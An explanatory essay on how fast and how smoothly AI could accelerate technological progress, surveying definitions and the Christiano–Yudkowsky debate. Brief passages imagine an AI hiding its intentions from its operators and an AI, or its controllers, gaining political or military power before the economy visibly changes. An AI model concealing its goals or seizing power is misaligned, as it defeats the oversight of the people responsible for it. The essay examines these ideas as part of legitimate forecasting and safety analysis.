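# How fast and how smooth the transition to much faster technological progress could be

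## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Takeoff speed usually means how quickly technological progress would go from its present pace to one many times faster if artificial intelligence (AI) came to do most of the work of invention. The period in between is called the transition, or takeoff. Could progress become ten or more times faster than it is today within about two years? Would there be a visible middle stage in which it ran at two, three or five times today's pace?

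At ten times today's pace, a decade of advances in medicine or materials would arrive in one year. Suppose the pace rose tenfold over exactly two years, by the same percentage each month. It would double after about seven months and reach five times its old level after about seventeen, so it would spend nearly ten months between those two speeds. Over the two years, the world would make as much progress as almost eight years at the old rate would bring. This transition would be fast because it is short, and smooth because the pace passes through every speed in between. A jump would skip the speeds in between, so nobody could observe progress at double the old pace. Writers define "fast" very differently; here it means about two years or less between a stated start and a stated end.

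### From Good to Christiano

The statistician I. J. Good sketched the idea in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times more to match that of a human baby. Spending a small percentage more would match that of the baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science at that stage, with fields such as medicine making "giant strides every month".

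The argument took its lasting form in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers often date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The argument implies that machines would improve but not how fast, since it holds whether a round of design takes a day or ten years and whether each round brings a large gain or a slight one.

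In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the prospects and dangers of machines far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared human-level intelligence to a railway station that the train would probably pass without slowing down. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the chapter on speed, sets out his reasoning. Bostrom treated the rate of improvement as the effort that goes into making a system smarter divided by the difficulty of making it smarter. Effort would rise once machines reached human level, first because success would attract money and people, and later because the system would supply much of the effort itself. Difficulty might stay level or fall. Bostrom concluded that the step from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though it could take decades or longer.

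Also in 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published the essay *Three impacts of machine intelligence*. Christiano expected economic growth, and especially intellectual progress, to become at least ten times faster, human wages to fall very far, and human values to stop being the only ones shaping the future. Four years might bring more change than the previous two hundred. But Christiano thought these changes were unlikely to happen "in discrete jumps". Growth had been accelerating for most of history, wages would start to fall for some workers long before machines could do every job, and companies could already pursue goals in ways that no individual can. Bostrom and Christiano both expected enormous change, but Christiano expected people to be able to see it building up.

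By 2026, people who build AI systems had joined the discussion. Staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, along with the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. This definition covers only progress in AI. Faster progress in other technologies would be a further step, and it might not happen at the same speed.

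### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity increases over a period, and the doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at that rate. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years, while one that grows by 30 per cent a year doubles in about 2.6 years. The same arithmetic applies to AI software, where progress is commonly measured by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency has doubled if a developer can reach a given level of performance with half the computation it used to take.

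Growth is exponential when the growth rate stays constant. Every doubling then takes the same time, although the yearly gains get bigger in absolute terms, which can look like acceleration. Exponential growth, however steep, therefore involves no transition to faster progress. For progress to become ten times faster, the doubling time has to shrink to a tenth.

In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks because the growth rate rises with size. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) uses an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Computing speeds had long been doubling at regular intervals. In the example, AI systems take over all the work of continuing this trend, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then run on machines that are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and the one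 after that a quarter of a year. The table compares this path with an exponential that starts from the same two-year doubling.

| Doublings completed | Size (start = 1) | Exponential: years elapsed | Hyperbolic: length of latest doubling | Hyperbolic: years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 years | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 year | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 months | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 3 months | 3.75 |
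| 5 | 32 | 10 | 6–7 weeks | 3.875 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | about a day and a half | 3.996 |

If the hyperbolic path continued, it would reach infinity at the end of year four. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes a real process would do this. Exponential growth in nature is usually the early part of an S-shaped curve that flattens when some resource runs short, and hyperbolic growth would also meet a limit, probably sooner. A hyperbolic curve can still describe part of the path well, perhaps one that covers a very wide range of capability in a short time.

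On a continuous curve of this path, growth reaches twice its starting rate after two years and ten times its starting rate after about 3.6 years. The whole rise takes more than two years, but the part from double to tenfold speed takes about nineteen months. Two people who agree about every point on the curve will disagree about whether the transition is fast if one starts the clock at the beginning and the other starts it at double speed. Growth also passes through every intermediate speed without a jump, spending less and less time at each.

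### What goes into AI progress

The first input is chips, which supply the computing power, or "compute", that developers use to train new models, run finished ones and try out ideas. The second is algorithms, the methods that turn compute into capability. The third is researchers, who find those methods. The fourth is experiments, because an idea that seems good in theory often fails when someone trains a model with it. The fifth is data for models to learn from.

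In recent years most of these inputs have grown together. *Thoughts by a non economist on AI and economics*, an essay on LessWrong, lists compute, staff, data and investment among them, and cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute used to train models has doubled about every six months. This makes it hard to predict future progress from past progress, because a developer with more chips can also test more ideas, and the effects of better ideas and more hardware are hard to separate. Such growth also gets harder to sustain each year, since each doubling of spending requires a larger increase than the last.

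AI can help with several of the inputs at once. It can improve chip designs or chip factories, make training cheaper, or improve the tools and instructions that surround a finished model. Chan and colleagues point out that better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately. Much of the recent debate is therefore about software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed.

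Technology has helped to improve technology before without causing an explosion. For example, engineers design computer chips with software that runs on earlier chips. The size of the effect depends on how much of the work the improved product does. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates this with Google. Suppose that Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and that its employees spend half a per cent of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05 per cent of its working time, so its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast, which is a negligible gain. If a 10 per cent improvement applied to nearly everything the employees did, the company would become almost 10 per cent more productive, and the effect on the next round would be noticeable. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which a system's own work becomes the main source of its further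 improvement.

AI that does AI research would raise the share towards 100%. At present, a company that wants more research effort has to hire people, and the supply of good researchers grows slowly. Once AI systems can do the work, better software also increases research effort, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI researcher, or faster or more capable ones. Chan and colleagues estimate how large this workforce could be. OpenAI has enough chips to generate around ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about twenty million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes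 AI systems that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's.

Twenty million researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster, and Chan and colleagues list several frictions that would limit the speedup. Many of the researchers would duplicate one another's work, and they would all need chips for their experiments. Good ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a long training run takes months no matter who starts it. But Chan and colleagues also say that if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast, AI progress would probably slow dramatically.

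Whether the loop speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, calls the condition for speeding up "self-sustaining acceleration". It holds when technology's growth rate rises as technology advances, with every outside input, such as the number of human researchers, held fixed. Holding inputs fixed is important because AI progress can also speed up simply because companies buy more chips and hire more people, and that kind of acceleration stops when the money runs out.

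### Start date, duration and extent

Arguments about AI often confuse three things: when the transition starts, how long it lasts and how far it goes. In 1962 Good guessed that the explosion would come in 1978. In a later passage, quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity*, Good called it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Both predictions about the start were wrong. That is good evidence about how hard such machines are to build, but little evidence about what would happen after someone built one. Bostrom (2009), in a short essay also called *Superintelligence*, treated the start date and the speed as separate questions. Bostrom wrote that human-level machines might be a couple of decades away, or many decades, or centuries, and that nobody was in a position to know which. Bostrom still thought the step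 from there to superintelligence was likely to be much quicker, taking weeks or even hours in one scenario. A person can consistently expect a transition that begins in 2060 and lasts a year, or one that has already begun and will last thirty years.

How long the transition takes also depends on which change is being measured. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes what AI systems can do, where people deploy them, and how far society changes as a result. It treats how fast capabilities improve and how fast AI spreads through the economy as separate disagreements. AI research could run ten times faster inside a few companies while hospitals and building sites worked much as before.

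Extent is how much faster progress becomes before it levels off. Progress might triple in speed within six months and stay there, which would be a short, limited transition. It might instead become a hundred times faster over thirty years. Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling and thought it unlikely. An editor's note at the end of the 1962 essay added that some scientific problems might remain unsolved for a very long time even with a high-quality artificial intelligence. Physical limits must stop the acceleration eventually, but nobody knows how far away they are.

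A calculation by Chan and colleagues gives values for two of the three and leaves the other open. It starts when AI systems do all the work of AI research, whenever that happens. The first doubling of software quality takes four and a half months, and each later one takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. As a result, AI progress is ten times faster after about seventeen months. The 76 per cent comes from historical estimates with wide margins of error. The calculation omits shortages of chips and data, and also the years of partial automation before its starting point, when much of any middle stage would fall.

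The length of the transition determines how much time institutions have to notice what is happening and respond. Laws and physical safeguards can take years to put in place. Sarma and colleagues warn that if very capable systems arrive in the late 2020s, even a yearly assessment will come too late to inform decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, argues that societies usually handle new problems through long deliberation and slow trial and error, and that a compressed transition would leave no time for either. Some dangers would also speed up more than the defences against them. Chan and colleagues note that AI might accelerate the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one patient at a time.

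## What counts as a fast transition, and what counts as a smooth one

Forecasters who predict a "fast takeoff" often have different events in mind. One may expect AI to go from human level to far beyond it in a weekend, while another may expect the world economy to double in a single year with little warning. The forecaster Matthew Barnett collected more than ten definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) after he found that people who argued for fast or slow takeoff often meant something quite different from what he had assumed. The definitions differ in which events mark the start and end of a takeoff and in what they measure between the two.

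### From one level of AI to another

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines takeoff as the transition from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence, which he describes, in a passage Barnett quotes, as "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". He classifies takeoffs by clock time. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. An eighteen-month transition is moderate on this scale but fast by the two-year standard.

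Both ends of Bostrom's interval are hard to locate. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. AI systems surpass people at some tasks long before others, so AI may not reach human level on any particular day. The researcher Tobias Baumann, whose proposal Barnett summarises, would therefore track the share of world economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems. Baumann also suggests that calendar years may be the wrong unit. If the economy or politics speeds up as well, the same period contains more change and perhaps more chances to respond.

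Recent forecasts use narrower milestones. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when an "automated coder" will fully automate coding and when superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, will follow. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses "takeoff" only for the period from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence and beyond. By that definition, a stage in which AI does half of the research comes before takeoff, however long it lasts and however much it speeds up progress.

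Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) starts from an earlier point. Its main measure is the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson weights each task by the money people earned from it in 2020, so a task that accounted for a tenth of all pay counts as a tenth of the total. AI could "readily" automate a task if an organisation that made it a priority could profitably adapt the work to AI in less than a year, and if there were enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task.

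This interval includes much of the period when AI is useful but incomplete, which Bostrom's and METR's intervals leave out. But nobody can straightforwardly measure it, as Davidson acknowledges.

### Doublings of world output

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) proposes a test that does not require anyone to rate machines. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete 4-year interval before the first 1-year interval in which it doubles. If the 1-year doubling comes without an earlier 4-year doubling, the takeoff is fast. Doubling in 4 years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with a recent rate of about 3 per cent. In a slow takeoff, AI visibly transforms the economy for several years before the change becomes extreme. Barnett points out that output might never double within a year, and calls this third possibility "no takeoff".

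Davidson adds two related measures. One is the time growth takes to rise from 5 per cent a year to 20 per cent. World growth last averaged more than 5 per cent over a five-year period in 1974, and Davidson expects people to struggle to keep up at 20 per cent. The other is the ratio between successive doubling times. In Davidson's example, output doubles in 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, so the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow, and does not name those in between.

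### Why smooth and slow are different

A family of simple curves separates the two properties. Let Y be world output and t the date in years, and suppose that

Y = C / (T − t)^a

Here C sets the scale, T is the date at which the formula would reach infinity, and a is a positive number that controls the shape. Solomonoff's example, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, is the curve with a = 1. Every curve in the family is smooth because the growth rate at time t is a/(T − t), which rises continuously.

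To see which of them pass the doubling test, let s be the number of years left before T. Output is proportional to 1/s^a, so it doubles whenever s shrinks by a factor of k = 2^(1/a). A doubling that begins with s years left ends with s/k years left, so it takes s(1 − 1/k) years. A doubling that takes L years therefore begins Lk/(k − 1) years before T and ends L/(k − 1) years before T.

So the 4-year doubling ends 4/(k − 1) years before T, and the first 1-year doubling begins k/(k − 1) years before T. The 4-year doubling ends before the 1-year doubling begins only if k is less than 4. Since k = 2^(1/a), a must be greater than 1/2. If a is exactly 1/2, the 4-year doubling ends just as the 1-year doubling begins.

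| a | 4-year doubling, in years before T | First 1-year doubling, in years before T | Doubling test | Time for growth to rise from 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 to 4.0 | 2.0 to 1.0 | Passes (slow) | 15 years |
| 0.5 | 5.3 to 1.3 | 1.3 to 0.3 | Boundary | 7.5 years |
| 0.3 | 4.4 to 0.4 | 1.1 to 0.1 | Fails (fast) | 4.5 years |

With a = 1, the first 1-year doubling ends seven years after the 4-year doubling starts. With a = 0.3, the first 1-year doubling starts about 1.1 years before T, but the 4-year doubling ends only about 0.4 years before T. The two overlap, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though neither curve has jumps. The factor k, which is also Davidson's ratio between successive doubling times, is 2 when a = 1 and about 10 when a = 0.3. It is 4 at the boundary between slow and fast, so Davidson's threshold for "fast" is the same as Christiano's on these curves.

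All this assumes "before" means that the 4-year doubling ends before the other begins. If it only had to start earlier, every curve in the family would pass and the test would be useless.

A path can fail the test without being fast in calendar time. On the curve with a = 0.3, growth is 3 per cent ten years before T and 30 per cent one year before T, so it takes nine years to rise from roughly today's rate to ten times that rate. For the same rise to take two years, a would have to be about one fifteenth.

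Conversely, a takeoff can count as slow even if the growth rate jumps. Suppose that annual growth rises overnight from 3 per cent to 19 per cent, stays there for five years, and then rises overnight to 100 per cent. Output completes a 4-year doubling before the first 1-year doubling starts, so the takeoff is slow despite both jumps.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, whose definition Barnett quotes, defines a discontinuity as a single technological advance that pushes some measure of progress far above its earlier trend. Its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate. If scores on a test had been rising by two points a year and a new system raised them by twenty at once, the discontinuity would be ten years. The result depends on which trend is extended. Barnett notes that technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so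 anyone who extended the earlier trend would have failed to predict the industrial revolution, even though no single invention caused it.

Calling a smooth takeoff "slow" also causes confusion about dates. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complained that people hear "slow" and assume the whole process will take longer. Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to finish sooner, because AI helps to build better AI throughout, while in a sharp takeoff developers make little serious use of AI for this purpose until near the end. Raemon suggests using "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

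### Years of progress in a single year

Another approach is to count how many years of progress at the old pace happen in one calendar year. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from Forethought, does this for AI. In the paper, one year of progress is a tenfold increase in effective compute (training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms), because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. The paper gives results for three and for ten years of progress happening within one year, or within four months. The old pace includes gains from both chips and software, whereas the fast progress in the paper has to come from software alone.

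"A decade of progress in a year" can describe very different gains, depending on the baseline. The essay *From AGI to Superintelligence* describes AI researchers compressing a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. It counts only algorithms, and puts the decade's gain at 100,000-fold or more. Ten years of progress in Forethought's unit is a ten-billion-fold gain.

Anthropic ran into a similar problem with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models. One threshold in the policy was AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic rewrote the definition. Doubling productivity is easier, since faster researchers may still have to wait for their experiments.

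The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, applies this kind of unit to physical technology, such as batteries, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields. On the classic fast view, physical technology hardly improves during the months when AI software becomes vastly superhuman, and then advances by centuries within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI has to automate the physical work of making chips and machines as well, so the same change takes several years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the dangers of AI expect research to go only modestly faster, or no faster at all.

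Of these measures, Cotra's is the closest to the pace of technological progress in general. It also explains how two people who both expect human-level AI within five years can disagree about most other things.

### Suddenness, speed-up, acceleration and final level

"Fast" can also refer to several different properties of a single path. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) separates these properties for the shift from human-driven to AI-driven AI progress.

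Suddenness is how long this changeover takes. To mark its start and end, Forethought compares how much 1 per cent more AI workers would speed up progress with how much 1 per cent more human workers would. The changeover begins when the extra AI workers would add more than a tenth as much speed as the extra people, and it ends when they would add more than nine tenths as much. Forethought calls these cut-offs arbitrary and thinks the changeover could last anywhere from months to decades.

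The initial speed-up is how much faster progress is at the end of the changeover than at the start, which could be a factor of 2 or 100. Acceleration is whether progress keeps getting faster after that. The final level is how far AI can improve before it reaches physical limits. Forethought treats the highest growth rate along the way as a separate quantity.

Suppose two companies each hand over their research to AI in six months, and progress becomes five times faster at both. At one company, each improvement makes the next one quicker, so the pace keeps rising. At the other, the remaining problems get harder as fast as the AI researchers get better, so the pace stays at five times the old one. The changeover is equally sudden at both, and an observer at the end of the six months could not tell them apart. They might even reach the same final level, years apart.

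There may also be more than one transition. Hardware takes much longer to improve than software, so Forethought treats software, chip design and chip production separately and expects several gradual transitions at different times. A transition can be sudden in software and gradual in chip production.

### Whether world output is the right thing to measure

The doubling test depends on world output, which critics say may speed up too late. Davidson accepts that economic signs may appear only long after someone has developed dangerous capabilities, and cites a similar critique by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo focuses on the point at which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. An AI system, or a group of people who control one, might gain political or military power before anyone had built the products and factories needed to accelerate the whole economy.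 Convincing officials that critics of an AI system are paranoid could take much less time than re-equipping the world's industries. Growth might then jump from 3 per cent to 300 per cent with no period at around 30 per cent, even though AI had been visibly improving for years.

Kokotajlo also describes the opposite case, in which a human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It might be clever enough to outmanoeuvre its opponents but far too expensive for ordinary work. Output could then double over four years before it first doubled in one, so the takeoff would count as slow even though the decisive events were sudden.

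Kokotajlo cites the European empires as a precedent. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, though growth in world output had not yet clearly picked up. Christiano replied that growth was already unusual by then in the leading countries. Britain's population, for instance, grew by 0.39 per cent a year between 1500 and 1700, up from 0.14 per cent over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo agreed that this weakened the example. The objection still holds if power can change hands faster than a new technology can spread.

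*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives another reason output might move late. It divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If the AI part starts very small and grows quickly, it hardly affects total output until it is nearly as large as the rest, and soon afterwards it makes up most of the total. Output would seem to surge suddenly even though AI had developed gradually.

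Christiano, replying to that post, worked out how quickly AI would have to grow for this to happen. If total output is the sum of AI and human output, and AI output triples every year, then four years before AI matches human output it produces 1/81 as much as people do. Counting human output as 1 unit, the total rises from 1.01 to 2 over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling. In the following year AI output goes from 1 to 3, and the total doubles from 2 to 4. Tripling every year is roughly the boundary, and faster growth would fail the test.

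Christiano thought that AI output was growing faster than this at the time, but expected several things to slow it down, including the need for people and machines to work together. Christiano also thought it fairly likely that the takeoff would be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending on how much value each measure assigns to AI research compared with other intellectual work.

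A stronger objection comes from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a commentary on *Takeoff speeds* followed by a discussion, Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly, because regulation and slow adoption would hold back every AI system too weak to get round them. On this view, there would be no 4-year doubling to serve as a warning. Yudkowsky accepts that this outcome would fail the doubling test, if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as a year in which output doubles.

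One reason to measure the transition by economic output is that governments already track it, while Davidson knows of no straightforward way to measure what AI systems can do across all cognitive tasks. Output also tends to rise with military power, technological progress and civilisation's total productive capacity, so a technology that changes all of those should eventually affect output too. Christiano also argues that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already bring almost as much growth and military strength. If he is right, great power should not arrive long before great wealth, but Yudkowsky disputes this.

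Output can still understate AI progress. In Davidson's model, even unlimited intellectual labour raises world output only about fourfold if the stock of equipment and the level of technology stay the same. Davidson reports both capability and output but trusts forecasts of capability more, because forecasting output requires extra guesses about equipment, regulation and adoption. A rise in output is good evidence that a transition has reached the wider economy, but steady output is weak evidence that no transition has begun inside AI companies.

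### Three invented paths

The table below applies the definitions to three invented paths. In the late surge, AI improves steadily for more than a decade, but employers adopt it widely only when it can do whole jobs. World output follows the curve with a = 0.3, and technology speeds up in step with it. On the path that begins in laboratories, AI research and invention accelerate within two years, but new products take longer because they need factories and permits. On the path with one leap, a single discovery brings ten years' worth of AI progress overnight. AI then improves at its old pace, and economic growth never exceeds 20 per cent a year. Davidson sets no dividing line for the time from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks, so the table uses two years.

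The late surge is fast only by the measures based on output, and the laboratory path is slow by those same measures. The path with one leap has the most AI progress in a single year, but its transition is by far the longest.

| Measure | Late surge | Laboratories first | One leap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological progress, from today's pace to ten times that | 9 years: not fast | 20 months: fast | 30 years: not fast |
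| Human-level AI to strong superintelligence | 6 years: moderate | 8 months: moderate | 25 years: slow |
| 4-year doubling of output before the first 1-year doubling | No, they overlap: fast | Yes: slow | No 1-year doubling: no takeoff |
| Largest ratio between successive doubling times of output | About 10: fast | 2: slow | 2: slow |
| AI able to automate 20% of tasks to 100% | 12 years: not fast | 18 months: fast | 15 years: not fast |
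| AI progress in the fastest year, at the old rate | 2 years: below both thresholds | 6 years: above three, below ten | 11 years: above both thresholds |
| Largest jump from one advance, in years of earlier AI progress | None: smooth | None: smooth | 10 years: not smooth |

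## Arguments that the transition must be smooth, and that it could jump

The best-known argument for a smooth transition is in Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Christiano revisited arguments the economist Robin Hanson had used against Yudkowsky in 2008, and added new ones.

The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

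1. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI system is easier to build, so somebody builds it first.
2. The worse version is already almost as useful.
3. Many well-funded groups are competing, so one of them will use the worse version as soon as it pays.
4. Large effects therefore come before the largest ones, and the most powerful AI arrives in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

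Suppose a company could spend $10 billion on an AI system capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, a rival could probably have spent $5 billion on a system that merely transformed several industries, and made enormous profits for six months. Christiano expects somebody to take that opportunity.

Premise 1 holds only if ability comes in degrees, with enough time between one degree and the next for people to use the weaker system. Premise 2 holds only if usefulness rises along with ability and society lets people use what they have built. Premise 3 holds only if investors know which line of research matters and have already spent heavily on it. Yudkowsky argued against all three in the 2021 exchange.

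### Thresholds

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first, but thinks the gap may be only days or hours. He compares this to a nuclear reactor. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the one before, the reaction dies out after producing about a thousand neutrons for every one that started it. If the factor is 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles about every 700 generations and keeps growing. An almost self-sustaining reactor existed only about an hour before the first self-sustaining one. An AI system that is mediocre at improving itself might likewise precede an excellent one by a month or less.

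Christiano replied that one can ask how long any AI system would take to improve itself enormously without human help. A system that needs two years must come before one that needs two hours, and Christiano guessed that this time would halve roughly every year. On this view, AI would take over from people as the main source of progress when it was about as fast as they were, not thousands of times faster. Cotra, who joined a later session, suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about the first system able to improve itself this way, which today's systems could not do in any amount of time. Yudkowsky expects that first system to be quick, while Christiano expects it to be slow and its successors to get steadily quicker.

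The reactor is weaker evidence for a jump than it looks. Growth per generation changes only slightly and smoothly, from minus 0.1 per cent to plus 0.1 per cent. The reaction is fast because a generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. In AI research, a generation lasts as long as it takes to find an improvement, test it and build the next system. So crossing a threshold can make progress run away, at a speed determined by the length of each generation.

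Against premise 2, Yudkowsky argues that an almost complete system may be worth very little. A self-driving car that copes with 99 per cent of situations has hardly any economic value on ordinary roads. An AI system that could hide 95 per cent of its intentions from its operators would have reason to behave well, whereas one that could hide all of them might act on them. In both cases, a small final improvement in ability produces nearly all the effect.

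Christiano expects most uses of AI to be more forgiving than this. His main example in 2021 was programming, where he expected the first coding assistants to be poor, the next ones to be slightly better, and each to save programmers a little more time. In his view, an earlier system could have done almost as well at anything the first catastrophic system could do.

The two also disagreed about Go. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go programs' progress even though it contained little new technology. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Christiano calculated that a successor to AlphaGo, about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, represented sixteen years of progress in about five. After some adjustments,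 his best guess was that DeepMind had reached this level ten years earlier than the trend predicted.

That is a large jump, and Christiano explained it by the lack of earlier investment. Individuals and small teams had written most Go programs, so easy improvements were still available to a big company. Christiano does not expect such improvements to remain in a field where many companies already spend billions. The explanation is plausible, but if it is right, progress is smooth only where investment is already heavy, so premise 2 depends on premise 3.

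### Chimpanzees and humans

Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the two species shared an ancestor only a few million years ago, yet only humans build spacecraft. If a somewhat larger brain and a few small changes made this difference, a modest improvement in an AI system might have a similarly large effect. Yudkowsky sees the chimpanzee brain as a clear case of a slightly worse version having far less than a tenth of the impact.

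Christiano replies that evolution selects for leaving more descendants, not for technological skill, and an animal gains little for itself by passing knowledge on to the next generation. If evolution had selected for technological skill, it might have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were fairly good at it, and the human lead would look much smaller. AI developers do select for usefulness, so the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee should already be useful.

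Yudkowsky thinks this misses the point, which is that such a step exists at all. The abilities that helped early humans chip flint axes and outwit one another turned out to be enough for nuclear physics, which none of their ancestors had needed. He concludes that some small change in design must open up many fields at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. He also doubts that the change was mainly one of size. Large dinosaurs could have supported bigger brains more easily than small primates could, so if size alone had helped enough, dinosaurs should have evolved them first. He infers that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable. Christiano agrees that algorithms matter, but he sees humans as continuing a trend, because chimpanzees are already exceptionally clever animals and brain growth had been speeding up in primates and birds.

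Christiano's reply does not cover the possibility that culture becomes useful abruptly even for those trying to develop it. If each attempt to teach a skill succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the skill reaches ten people on average before the chain breaks. If 95 per cent of attempts succeed, it reaches twenty. This small improvement in learning doubles how long knowledge survives, and the next one has an even larger effect. Developers who aimed directly for such an ability would therefore still see its usefulness rise steeply at some point.

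AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also questions whether people owe their success to individual intelligence rather than to language and other ways of pooling ideas. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that gradual changes in design can have abrupt results, but it is a single case and gives little evidence of how often this happens when people are designing for the result.

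### Secrets and regulation

Premise 3 assumes that the important research is easy to see. Yudkowsky thinks this has often been false in the history of technology. The Wright brothers worked outside the centre of the transport industry, and the first atomic bomb was a strange prototype outside ordinary weapons research. AI companies could spend a trillion dollars and still neglect the idea that matters most, and one group could then put a billion dollars into it before anyone else has spent a hundred million. He accepts that AI might develop like the chip industry, where large competitors follow a known path in many small steps, but sees no reason to assume it will.

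Christiano answers that neglected inventions usually start out unimportant. The first aeroplane was not much use, and by the time aeroplanes had improved enough to matter, a whole industry was working on them. He treats nuclear weapons as the extreme case, but even the Manhattan Project took years, and the country that ran it accounted for about a third of the world's spending on munitions. An equally sudden advance in AI would probably also come from one of the biggest spenders, after visible effort. But Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, because a sudden increase in spending can buy several years of progress at once.

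Regulation affects premise 2, since a useful system changes little if nobody is allowed to use it. Yudkowsky gives the example of vaccines. Scientists can already design one in about a day, and the rest of the time is spent getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make almost no difference. Similarly, robots that can build houses don't help builders who can't get permission to build.

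Christiano thinks houses and medicine are the wrong examples, because explosive growth would start with chips, data centres, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and factories. He would be surprised if every country refused to build them. Cotra added that companies can use AI in their own software, chip design and logistics without asking a regulator or a customer. This is a good reply for AI research, because the companies that make AI researchers are also their most important early customers. It is less convincing for the economy as a whole.

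The objection also makes the dispute hard to settle in advance, because many people besides Yudkowsky expect the economy to look ordinary for years. The two struggled to find anything to bet on, though they later agreed on a bet about a mathematics contest.

### Other ways progress could jump

AI Impacts lists eleven arguments for a jump around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. AI Impacts finds none of them strong enough to raise the chance of a large jump above the usual rate for technologies, which is very low, but considers the question open. Several of the mechanisms proposed in these arguments would produce rapid but continuous progress instead of a jump.

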